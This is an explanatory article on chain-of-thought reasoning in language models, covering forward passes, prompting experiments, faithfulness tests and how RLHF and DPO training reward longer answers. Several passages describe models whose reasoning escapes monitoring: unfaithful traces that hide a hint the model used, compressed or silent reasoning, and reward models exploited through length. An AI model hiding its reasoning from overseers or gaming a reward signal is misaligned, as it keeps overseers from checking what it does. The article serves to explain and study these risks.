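# Why AI models differ in whether they write out their reasoning

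## What does it mean for a model to reason in writing or to stay silent?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When a user asks it a hard question, it may write out intermediate steps before its answer, sometimes for many pages, or it may answer straight away. Often a single model does both, depending on the question, the settings and how its developer trained it. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought (CoT). The recorded chain of thought of one run is its reasoning trace, and a run with an empty or nearly empty trace is a silent run.

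Written steps take time and computing power, and they can change which problems a model gets right. People can also inspect them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent watches another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text.

### Tokens and forward passes

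Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network runs its layers over all the text so far, from the bottom layer to the top, and arrives at a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One such run is a forward pass. Software then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the next pass begins. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on making reasoning shorter, writes the whole process as a product:

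$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of n tokens, and y with the subscript "<t" is the part of the response before token t. The probability of a whole response is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The formula is the same for reasoning and answer tokens. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two special markers and its answer after them, but it generates both by the same process.

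A forward pass has a limited number of layers, which limits how many steps the network can carry out in sequence before it has to produce a token. Some steps need the results of earlier ones, such as adding 6 to the result of a subtraction. A long problem may contain hundreds of steps that depend on each other in this way.

Later passes can reuse some earlier work, because each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. But this information only travels upwards. The top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only as the token that the pass produced, which the next pass takes as input. Once the model has written "3", the next pass can start from 3 without having to derive it.

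In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens at some point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

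The threshold for "sufficiently long" varies from model to model and is rising. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written trace. One such change drew public attention in September 2026: OpenAI's use of "recurrent depth", also known as looped Transformers, in part of its Astra model. This design sends information through some of the same layers more than once within a pass. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

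### One problem, three answers

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how a model can answer the same word problem with or without written reasoning. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model is asked how many apples it has now. When the prompt contains a sample problem with only its answer, the model in the paper's illustration also gives only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the sample problem includes worked steps, the model writes that 23 − 20 leaves 3 and that 3 + 6 makes 9, and correctly answers 9.

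If the model gives its number first and the steps afterwards, the steps cannot have helped it reach the number, though the page looks much the same to a reader. The steps then serve as an explanation of the answer, and if the number is 27, they may well explain why 27 is right. Wei and colleagues remark that explanations in earlier research typically came after the answer in this way.

They also measured how much the order matters, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They put worked examples in different formats into the prompt and counted correct answers on three tasks: solving school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, joining the last letters of several words, and working out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone. In one version the model wrote only a row of dots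 before its answer, which gave it extra forward passes but no content to build on.

| What LaMDA wrote | Word problems | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 77.5% | 99.6% |

The coin task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Writing the steps after the answer produced no gain on any of the three tasks. Writing dots produced almost no gain, which suggests that LaMDA needed the content of the intermediate tokens and not just the additional passes.

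The scores are now out of date. By December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But however strong the model is, text that comes after an answer played no part in producing it.

Text that comes before an answer is a harder case, because it may or may not have produced the answer. Wei and colleagues give an example in which 36 penguins are sunbathing in the snow. A third go for a swim, another third go into a cave, and the model is asked how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then answered 12. The answer is right, but the trace leaves out the subtraction that would lead to it, and Wei and colleagues classed the answer as correct by chance. Researchers use the word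 faithfulness for how far a trace reflects what determined the answer.

### Four things that look like silence

Someone who sees an answer and no useful reasoning may be looking at any of four situations, and they have different causes.

A run is silent when the model writes no reasoning. In an ordinary model, the answer then starts right after the prompt, while in a reasoning model, the marker that closes the reasoning trace comes directly after the one that opens it. What follows is mainly about silent runs.

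In other cases, the model writes a trace, but the company that runs it withholds the text or shows users only a summary. Outsiders easily confuse this with the previous case. When Astra came out, rumours spread that it was "hiding" its reasoning trace, and *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines whether the looped layers had anything to do with it. Looping happens inside a forward pass, while withholding is a company's decision about what to display. Korbak and colleagues note that visible traces would let users spot and report problems. They also worry that publishing traces would push developers to train them to "look safe", which could make them less informative, and they don't recommend for or against publication.

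In other cases the model writes a trace but leaves out something that influenced the answer. For example, a prompt might contain a hint at the answer, and the model might follow the hint while writing a plausible derivation that never mentions it. Readers can't learn from the trace that the model used the hint, so the run is effectively silent on the point they would most want to know about.

Finally, a trace can be too compressed to follow, with its steps reduced to fragments or a private shorthand. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) treats compression as one of several ways a chain of thought loses monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. In Bakker and Anwar's experiments, additional training restored some of the monitorability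 lost to compression. Length penalties are one possible cause of such text. Another may be training that rewards only outcomes, since Korbak and colleagues point to earlier research in which models trained this way drifted away from legible English.

The four cases also differ in who could find out more about the model's reasoning. A developer can read a withheld trace and, with some effort, may be able to decode a compressed one. If the model wrote nothing, an overseer has to rely on the model's actions and the numbers inside the network.

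### Writing as a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. An ordinary model gives some probability to tokens that begin an answer and some to tokens that begin written reasoning, and the token it samples strongly influences the text that follows. It therefore needs no separate component to decide whether to reason about a question.

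Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, showed this with PaLM-2 Large, a Google model that had only been pretrained. Researchers who want a model's best guess normally take the most probable token at every step. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate response from each of the model's ten most probable first tokens, then took the most probable token at every later step.

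One test question is how much 16 glasses cost if each glass is $5 but every second one costs only 60% of that price. When the model started its answer with the top-ranked first token, it went straight to $60, which is wrong. Several lower-ranked tokens led to the same answer. The tenth-ranked token began a sentence with "We can calculate", and the working that followed reached the correct answer of $64, which is eight glasses at $5 plus eight at $3.

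PaLM-2 Large solved 34.8% of the GSM8K word problems when it always chose the most probable next token. The same model solved 63.2% when Wang and Zhou tried ten openings for each problem and weighted the final answers by the model's confidence in them. It could already work through many of these problems, but it usually didn't when it began with its most probable opening.

Drawing ten responses at random and taking the most common answer reached only 40.6% accuracy, because the model favoured direct answers so strongly that few responses began any other way. Forcing a different token later in the response often failed too, because once the model had started with "5", it seldom recovered from a wrong path. The result has limits, since on complex artificial tasks Wang and Zhou found fewer ready-made reasoning paths, and the model did need worked examples to show it how to proceed.

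Suppose a model starts its answer with a digit in 90 of 100 runs and with a word such as "We" in the other 10, and writes out steps only after the word. If training reverses those two figures, the model will write out steps in most runs, though it has learned no new arithmetic. Later tokens can have a similar influence. In two small reasoning models that *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) examined, a step that began with "Wait" turned into self-correction more than 90% of the time.

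### From a prompting trick to a trained habit

Having models write intermediate steps is an older idea than the name "chain of thought". *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, mentions the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations, particularly for computer programs. Wei and colleagues then found that a large model needed no special training to do this. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the share of GSM8K problems that Google's PaLM solved from 17.9% to 56.9%. The method helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than without them.

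A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. Both techniques leave the network unchanged and instead change the text it continues, so that written reasoning is likely to come next.

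Training changes the network, and so can make working the likely continuation without any such prompt. Developers usually train a reasoning model in four stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which contains bare answers as well as worked solutions.
2. In instruction tuning, developers train it on sample requests paired with good responses, and many of those responses include written steps.
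3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.
4. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, and training makes the token sequences that ended in a correct answer more probable.

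Instruction tuning already changes a model's default behavior a good deal. The instruction-tuned PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8% on GSM8K, not far above the score Wang and Zhou got from the pretrained version by changing only how they chose its tokens.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers produced the reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. According to Korbak and colleagues, the pure form of this training does not grade the written reasoning. The reward depends on the final answer, and the steps become more probable only because they tend to lead to correct answers. Models in 2022 wrote out steps when the prompt called for them. Reasoning models do so by default because runs with written steps earned more reward during training. When runs without written steps earn just as much reward and writing is penalized in some way, the same process makes the model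 more likely to leave the steps out.

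## On which tasks does written reasoning help, and when do models skip it?

Written reasoning helps on questions that need a long series of steps, each building on earlier results, because a single forward pass can run out of layers before it reaches the last step. It adds nothing when a question needs only a fact that the network has stored.

### Counting the steps that depend on each other

A model can name the capital of Australia by looking up one stored association, without first working out anything else.

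Multiplying 347 by 286 takes more work. The school method has nine products of single digits, and a network could compute them all at once because none depends on another. But the columns have to be added in order, because each needs the carry from the column to its right. The units column comes to 42, so 4 carries into the tens column. That brings the tens column to 84, so 8 carries into the hundreds column, and so on through five columns to 99,242. For two 20-digit numbers, a network could still compute all 400 digit products at once, but with this method it would have to work through 39 columns in order.

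Multiplication doesn't require the long series of steps used in the school method. Computer scientists know circuits of fixed depth that work out all the carries together. But a model can use this shortcut only if it happened to learn it during training.

For some problems nobody knows such a shortcut. One example is working out where each of five cups ends up after a hundred shuffles. No known method with a fixed number of layers works for every number of shuffles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small Transformers on this problem and on two others that researchers believe are similar, repeated squaring and working out the output of a logic circuit. Without written steps, the models needed a great many layers or failed altogether, but with them they succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number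 of layers. Adding up numbers and keeping the remainder, which a network can do in parallel, was much easier, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version.

The theory behind these results treats a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. A Transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so its circuit gets wider on longer inputs but not deeper. This limits it to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve if they also have majority-vote gates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how this limit changes when the model can write intermediate tokens before answering.

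| Written steps for an input of length n | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and no known reasoning problem for which it helps |
| About n | Any task that means moving between a fixed set of states, such as tracking the cups |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

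Li and colleagues proved that a Transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

These proofs assume slightly idealized Transformers, and the claim that written steps add real power depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions about which problems are harder than others. The proofs have held up so far. The 2026 overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes that essentially all known results still place Transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

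The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they give no figure for a particular model. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tried to connect them to measured accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,s)} \Pr_{x,\,r}\left[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,\right]$$

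Here x is a random problem of length n, y(x) is its correct answer, r is a string of random bits that the circuit may use, and C ranges over all circuits with depth at most d and at most n^s gates. A model that answers in one pass is such a circuit, so no training can raise its accuracy above the ceiling.

He and colleagues tested this on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, where guessing scores 1.7%. Small models that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle solved every problem, up to 128 shuffles. When they replaced this text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models they trained to answer without writing could track about 8 shuffles with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. These models can track more shuffles than they have layers, probably because a network can combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and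 so on.

He and colleagues described the same puzzle in words to much larger open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and these did worse. The largest solved 62% of the four-shuffle problems when it could write out its reasoning. Without writing, none scored above 3%. Lack of depth can't explain this, since a model with only four layers had learned to track 30 shuffles in one pass. The Qwen3 models had presumably never been trained to do the task without writing. Without written reasoning, they also failed on two easier puzzles that a shallow circuit can in principle solve perfectly.

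A model may therefore need to write out its reasoning because it has too few layers for the problem, or because it never learned to solve the problem in fewer steps. More training can remove only the second obstacle.

### Where written steps raise accuracy

Nobody knows the ceilings of ordinary tasks such as exam questions, so researchers compare models' accuracy on them with and without written steps. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 1,218 such comparisons in 110 of them. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

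Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with and without written reasoning, and found the same pattern. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K's school math problems and 41.6 on MATH, a harder mathematics set. There was little or no gain on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading. For example, one commonsense question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer, a waterfall, requires no calculation.

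Written steps raised scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects, but as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. On GSM8K, a model first wrote a short Python program that set out the calculation. It then either stated the result at once, worked through the program in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter. On many of the datasets, having the program accounted for only a minor part of the gain. Working through it in writing accounted for much more, and using the interpreter usually did better still. This fits the argument about depth, because the steps listed in a program still have to be carried out in order.

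The models dated from 2024 or earlier and wrote out steps because they were prompted to. The comparison favored written reasoning, as Sprague and colleagues acknowledge, because a long response uses more computing power than a short one. Even so, the gains outside mathematics and logic were tiny.

*BrainBench* (2026) tested models trained to reason on commonsense questions designed to mislead, and found that extended reasoning helped on some kinds. It helped, for example, on questions about what a speaker really means, where the model has to look past the literal wording and the extra text gave it room to reconsider. So the near-zero average benefit that Sprague and colleagues found for common sense probably doesn't hold for every kind of question or every later model.

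### Where written steps lower accuracy

Extended reasoning made results worse on other BrainBench questions, including naive physics questions and trick questions about which part of a sentence a phrase applies to. The model's first answer was sometimes right, and a longer trace gave it more chances to abandon that answer.

Psychologists have long known that deliberating makes people worse at some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave models six such tasks. Writing out their reasoning made the models worse at three of them: learning statistical patterns implicitly, recognizing images, and sorting items by a pattern that has exceptions. People often make these judgements well without being able to explain how. A model that has to state a rule before it answers may settle on one that is easy to state but wrong. Because only half of the tasks showed the effect,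 human experience is at best a rough guide to when a model should skip written reasoning.

A similar problem appears in theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what somebody else believes or wants. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and that models did best with a moderate amount. Capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, so the length itself seems to have caused some of them, though hard questions may also lead to longer reasoning.

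Reasoning can also replace an action that a model needed to take. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that tried to do a computation entirely in its written reasoning and confidently gave a wrong answer. With reasoning switched off, the same model sent the problem to a code tool and got it right. In another case, the model reasoned that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching for it.

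The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning traces get longer. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarizes earlier work that gives this explanation and finds that the best trace length gets shorter as models become more capable. The paper instead proposes that the errors come from the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens.

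### What a request for reasoning still adds

In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt could more than quadruple a model's score on an arithmetic test. By 2025 the effect was small. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, gave eight models 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and ran each condition 25 times. When told to think step by step, models without reasoning training improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20 to 80% longer. The newsletter *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) reports the gains as 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini.

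A reasoning model writes a trace whether or not the user asks for one, so the experiment measured only how much the request helped. It doesn't show that written reasoning had stopped being useful. Among the other models, the gain was larger for those that didn't already work step by step by default, which fits this interpretation.

### What models write when nobody asks

An early sign of this change came in April 2023, when Chen (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, found that telling ChatGPT to think step by step no longer helped on arithmetic. The model already wrote out its steps without being told to, and usually scored best with no instruction. The instruction still raised accuracy on other kinds of reasoning task.

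Chen suggested that ChatGPT had probably been trained on these arithmetic datasets together with step-by-step instructions, so the questions alone were enough to trigger the steps. If so, outsiders could learn something about a model's training data from which questions it reasons through unprompted. But Chen inferred this without access to the data, and a general habit of showing work in arithmetic would look much the same. Either way, a model may write out steps for one type of question because of its training data rather than any assessment that the steps are needed.

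A model that usually writes out its reasoning may not always need to. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested ChatGPT models on puzzles from the cognitive reflection test, whose obvious answers are wrong. The models tended to write out their reasoning. When the researchers told them to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation, accuracy fell, but the models still solved a large majority of the puzzles. Without that instruction, ChatGPT-4 had solved 24% of the puzzles with no written steps.

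Models may also skip written reasoning when a prompt asks for it. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) had GPT-4 rate social situations on a numerical scale, with "Let's think step-by-step" added to each prompt. GPT-4 sometimes wrote its reasons first, but at other times it gave only a score or gave the score before the reasons. A stricter prompt got it to put the reasons first, but its ratings then matched people's ratings less well than when the prompt didn't ask for reasons.

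Wang and Zhou found the opposite case, in which a model answered directly although it would have done better by writing out its reasoning. They asked PaLM-2 Large whether various celebrities were born in an even or an odd year, which requires recalling the year and then checking whether it is even. For Nicolas Cage, the model's most probable response was that he was born in an odd year. A less probable response began with "1964" and correctly continued with "an even year".

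Over 100 celebrities, the most probable response was right 57% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. When Wang and Zhou tried ten openings instead, accuracy rose to 95%. When they used only the most probable response, larger versions of PaLM-2 did no better than smaller ones. The model could recall the birth year and tell odd from even, but it rarely wrote the year out. Wang and Zhou suggest that pretraining text contains mostly simple questions with direct answers, which inclines a model to treat every question as simple.

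Choosing a different opening helped less as problems got longer. Accuracy rose from 70% to 94% when a coin might have been flipped twice, but only from 48% to 55% with four possible flips. The model could usually find a correct path when the solution took one or two steps, but struggled with three or more.

Reasoning models now tend to write too much reasoning rather than too little. The survey of large reasoning models cites cases in which they write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for hardly any gain. Some keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, or set aside a correct answer the user has supplied and start the problem again.

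So you can't reliably tell whether written reasoning helps a model by checking whether the model wrote any. Researchers have to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

### Necessary and optional traces

A reasoning trace is necessary if the model can't reliably reach its answer without it, and optional if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Whether a trace is necessary depends on the model as well as the task, because one model may need to write out its reasoning for a problem that another can solve in a single pass.

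He et al. let open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their written reasoning on mathematics problems, then deleted it and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on the 500 problems in MATH-500. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems. Without their reasoning, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model did best.

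Shuffling the sentences of a reasoning trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model had already found the answer while writing the trace and one of the sentences stated it. The model needed the trace to find the answer, but then only had to copy it from the text. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of each trace on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the retained text already contained the answer to 38% of them.

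These losses don't prove that the problems can't be solved in a single pass. The best score a model could reach on mathematics benchmarks without written reasoning is unknown, and a model did badly without it on the cup puzzles, which it could have learned to solve silently. Newer models solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had asked the same question about a wider range of tasks. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, made the model answer from the part before the cut, and recorded how often its answer differed from the original. The last column of the table averages this over the cutting points, so a score of 0 would mean the answer never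 changed.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Dependence on trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
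| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets. On most of the science questions, the model would have given the same answer without first writing several sentences of reasoning.

On LogiQA, unlike the other tasks, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, so it must have turned right answers into wrong ones nearly as often as the reverse. For someone who reads traces to learn why a model answered as it did, how often the trace changes the answer matters more than how much it improves accuracy.

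Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the question is what share of the population has at least four. The answer is 7.2%. They changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead. In general, inserted mistakes changed the answer on the same tasks where cutting the reasoning short did.

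Dependence on the written trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little from written steps, probably because they couldn't use them well. To control the difficulty, Lanham and colleagues gave models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models depended less on the trace at each difficulty level, and models of every size depended less on it for easier sums.

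Lanham and colleagues took low dependence on the trace as a sign of less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects that a larger model may have absorbed into its weights the knowledge that a smaller one has to write down. The larger model then gives the same answer without the trace, but the trace may still describe correct grounds for that answer. The measurement is therefore better evidence of whether a trace was necessary than of whether it was faithful.

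Later experiments found a similar trend with size in reasoning models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from the numbers inside the network while the model was still reasoning. On MMLU questions, the probes were more accurate at the start of the reasoning for larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 than for smaller ones, though results for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar. The comparison left out GPQA Diamond questions, which were too hard for the smaller models.

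*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a model's response, the model's chance of reaching the right answer. In Qwen3 models, the share of responses for which this chance was high from the first step rose from 24% to 61% when reasoning mode was on, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models. The paper concludes that in these cases the problem is in effect solved before the response begins. That may be true for some problems, but a model that reliably carries out a long calculation also has a high chance of success from the start, and it would lose that chance if it had to answer before writing the calculation down.

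## How did training come to reward long answers and long reasoning?

Two kinds of training led models to write more. RLHF mostly lengthened the answers users read, because reward models tended to score long answers higher. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly lengthened the reasoning traces, even though length itself earned no reward.

### How a reward model comes to reward length

A reward model takes in a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score R(x, y). Developers usually fit these scores to people's choices between pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

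$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The preference data don't include people's reasons, so the reward model can use any feature that tends to go with being preferred to fit the data, and length is very easy to pick up. Longer answers are often better because they cover more, but a reward model that has learned to score length will also give points for padding. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). If adding a hundred words raises the score more reliably than correcting a fact, the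 model mostly learns to add words.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much training rewarded longer answers, using three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, with upvotes deciding which is preferred. RLCD contains dialogue replies from a model that was instructed to write both good and bad ones, so nobody had to choose between them. For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model, then used it with PPO to train a version of Meta's Llama-7B that had already been trained on sample answers.

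| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length doesn't explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

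The fourth row comes from sorting answers into groups of similar length and comparing scores before and after PPO within each group. If PPO had taught the model to write better answers, scores should have risen among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, those scores hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, probably because the answers there were already close to the maximum length when PPO began.

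For the last row, they threw out the reward model and used a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. An answer of exactly L tokens gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. For the win rates, OpenAI models judged the answers in place of humans, comparing each trained model's answers with those from before PPO. By this measure, the formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons.

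The judges may have favored long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues, who acknowledge this possible bias, took the longest of eight answers from the model before PPO, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained for length. Training for length apparently also made the answers more descriptive. They think this is because PPO includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which discourages repetition and other filler. Without the penalty, the win rates of the model trained for length dropped to 53% and 51%.

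In all three datasets, always picking the longer answer would have been only a little better than guessing. The reward models' scores still correlated strongly with length, between 0.55 and 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that their confidence stayed low on most pairs. The few confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including when it was the wrong choice.

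No remedy worked on all three datasets. The best result was on Stack, where Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training. The simulated judges preferred these to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time. The same balancing barely reduced the correlation between score and length on RLCD.

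### Length bias without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model without a separate reward model. It makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the model. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the length problem remained. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens, about 5% more than the 75.7 for rejected answers. DPO amplified this slight difference, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on the data wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

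Their correction subtracts a small cost α for every token from the reward that DPO implicitly uses. Training then maximizes the log of the logistic function of

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π_θ the model in training, π_ref the frozen copy, and β a setting that limits how far the two can drift apart. Without the last term, this is ordinary DPO. When the preferred answer is longer, the last term is positive and already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from that pair. When the preferred answer is shorter, the model learns more.

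With this change, answers stayed close to their average length before DPO. Park and colleagues then compared corrected and ordinary models whose answers had the same average length, using GPT-4 as the judge. The corrected models' win rates were about 20% higher on dialogue and about 15% higher on summaries. So a model can learn from people's preferences without learning to write much more.

### Benchmarks that paid for length

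Developers had little reason to apply such corrections while popular benchmarks also gave long answers higher scores. AlpacaEval, for example, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simple instruction could raise the score. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

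They fixed this with a regression that splits each verdict into three parts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction}\right)$$

Setting the length term to zero, after fitting all three terms to past verdicts, estimates what the win rate would be if both models had written equally long answers. The baseline's score then ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although a difference of this size could be chance (p = 0.07).

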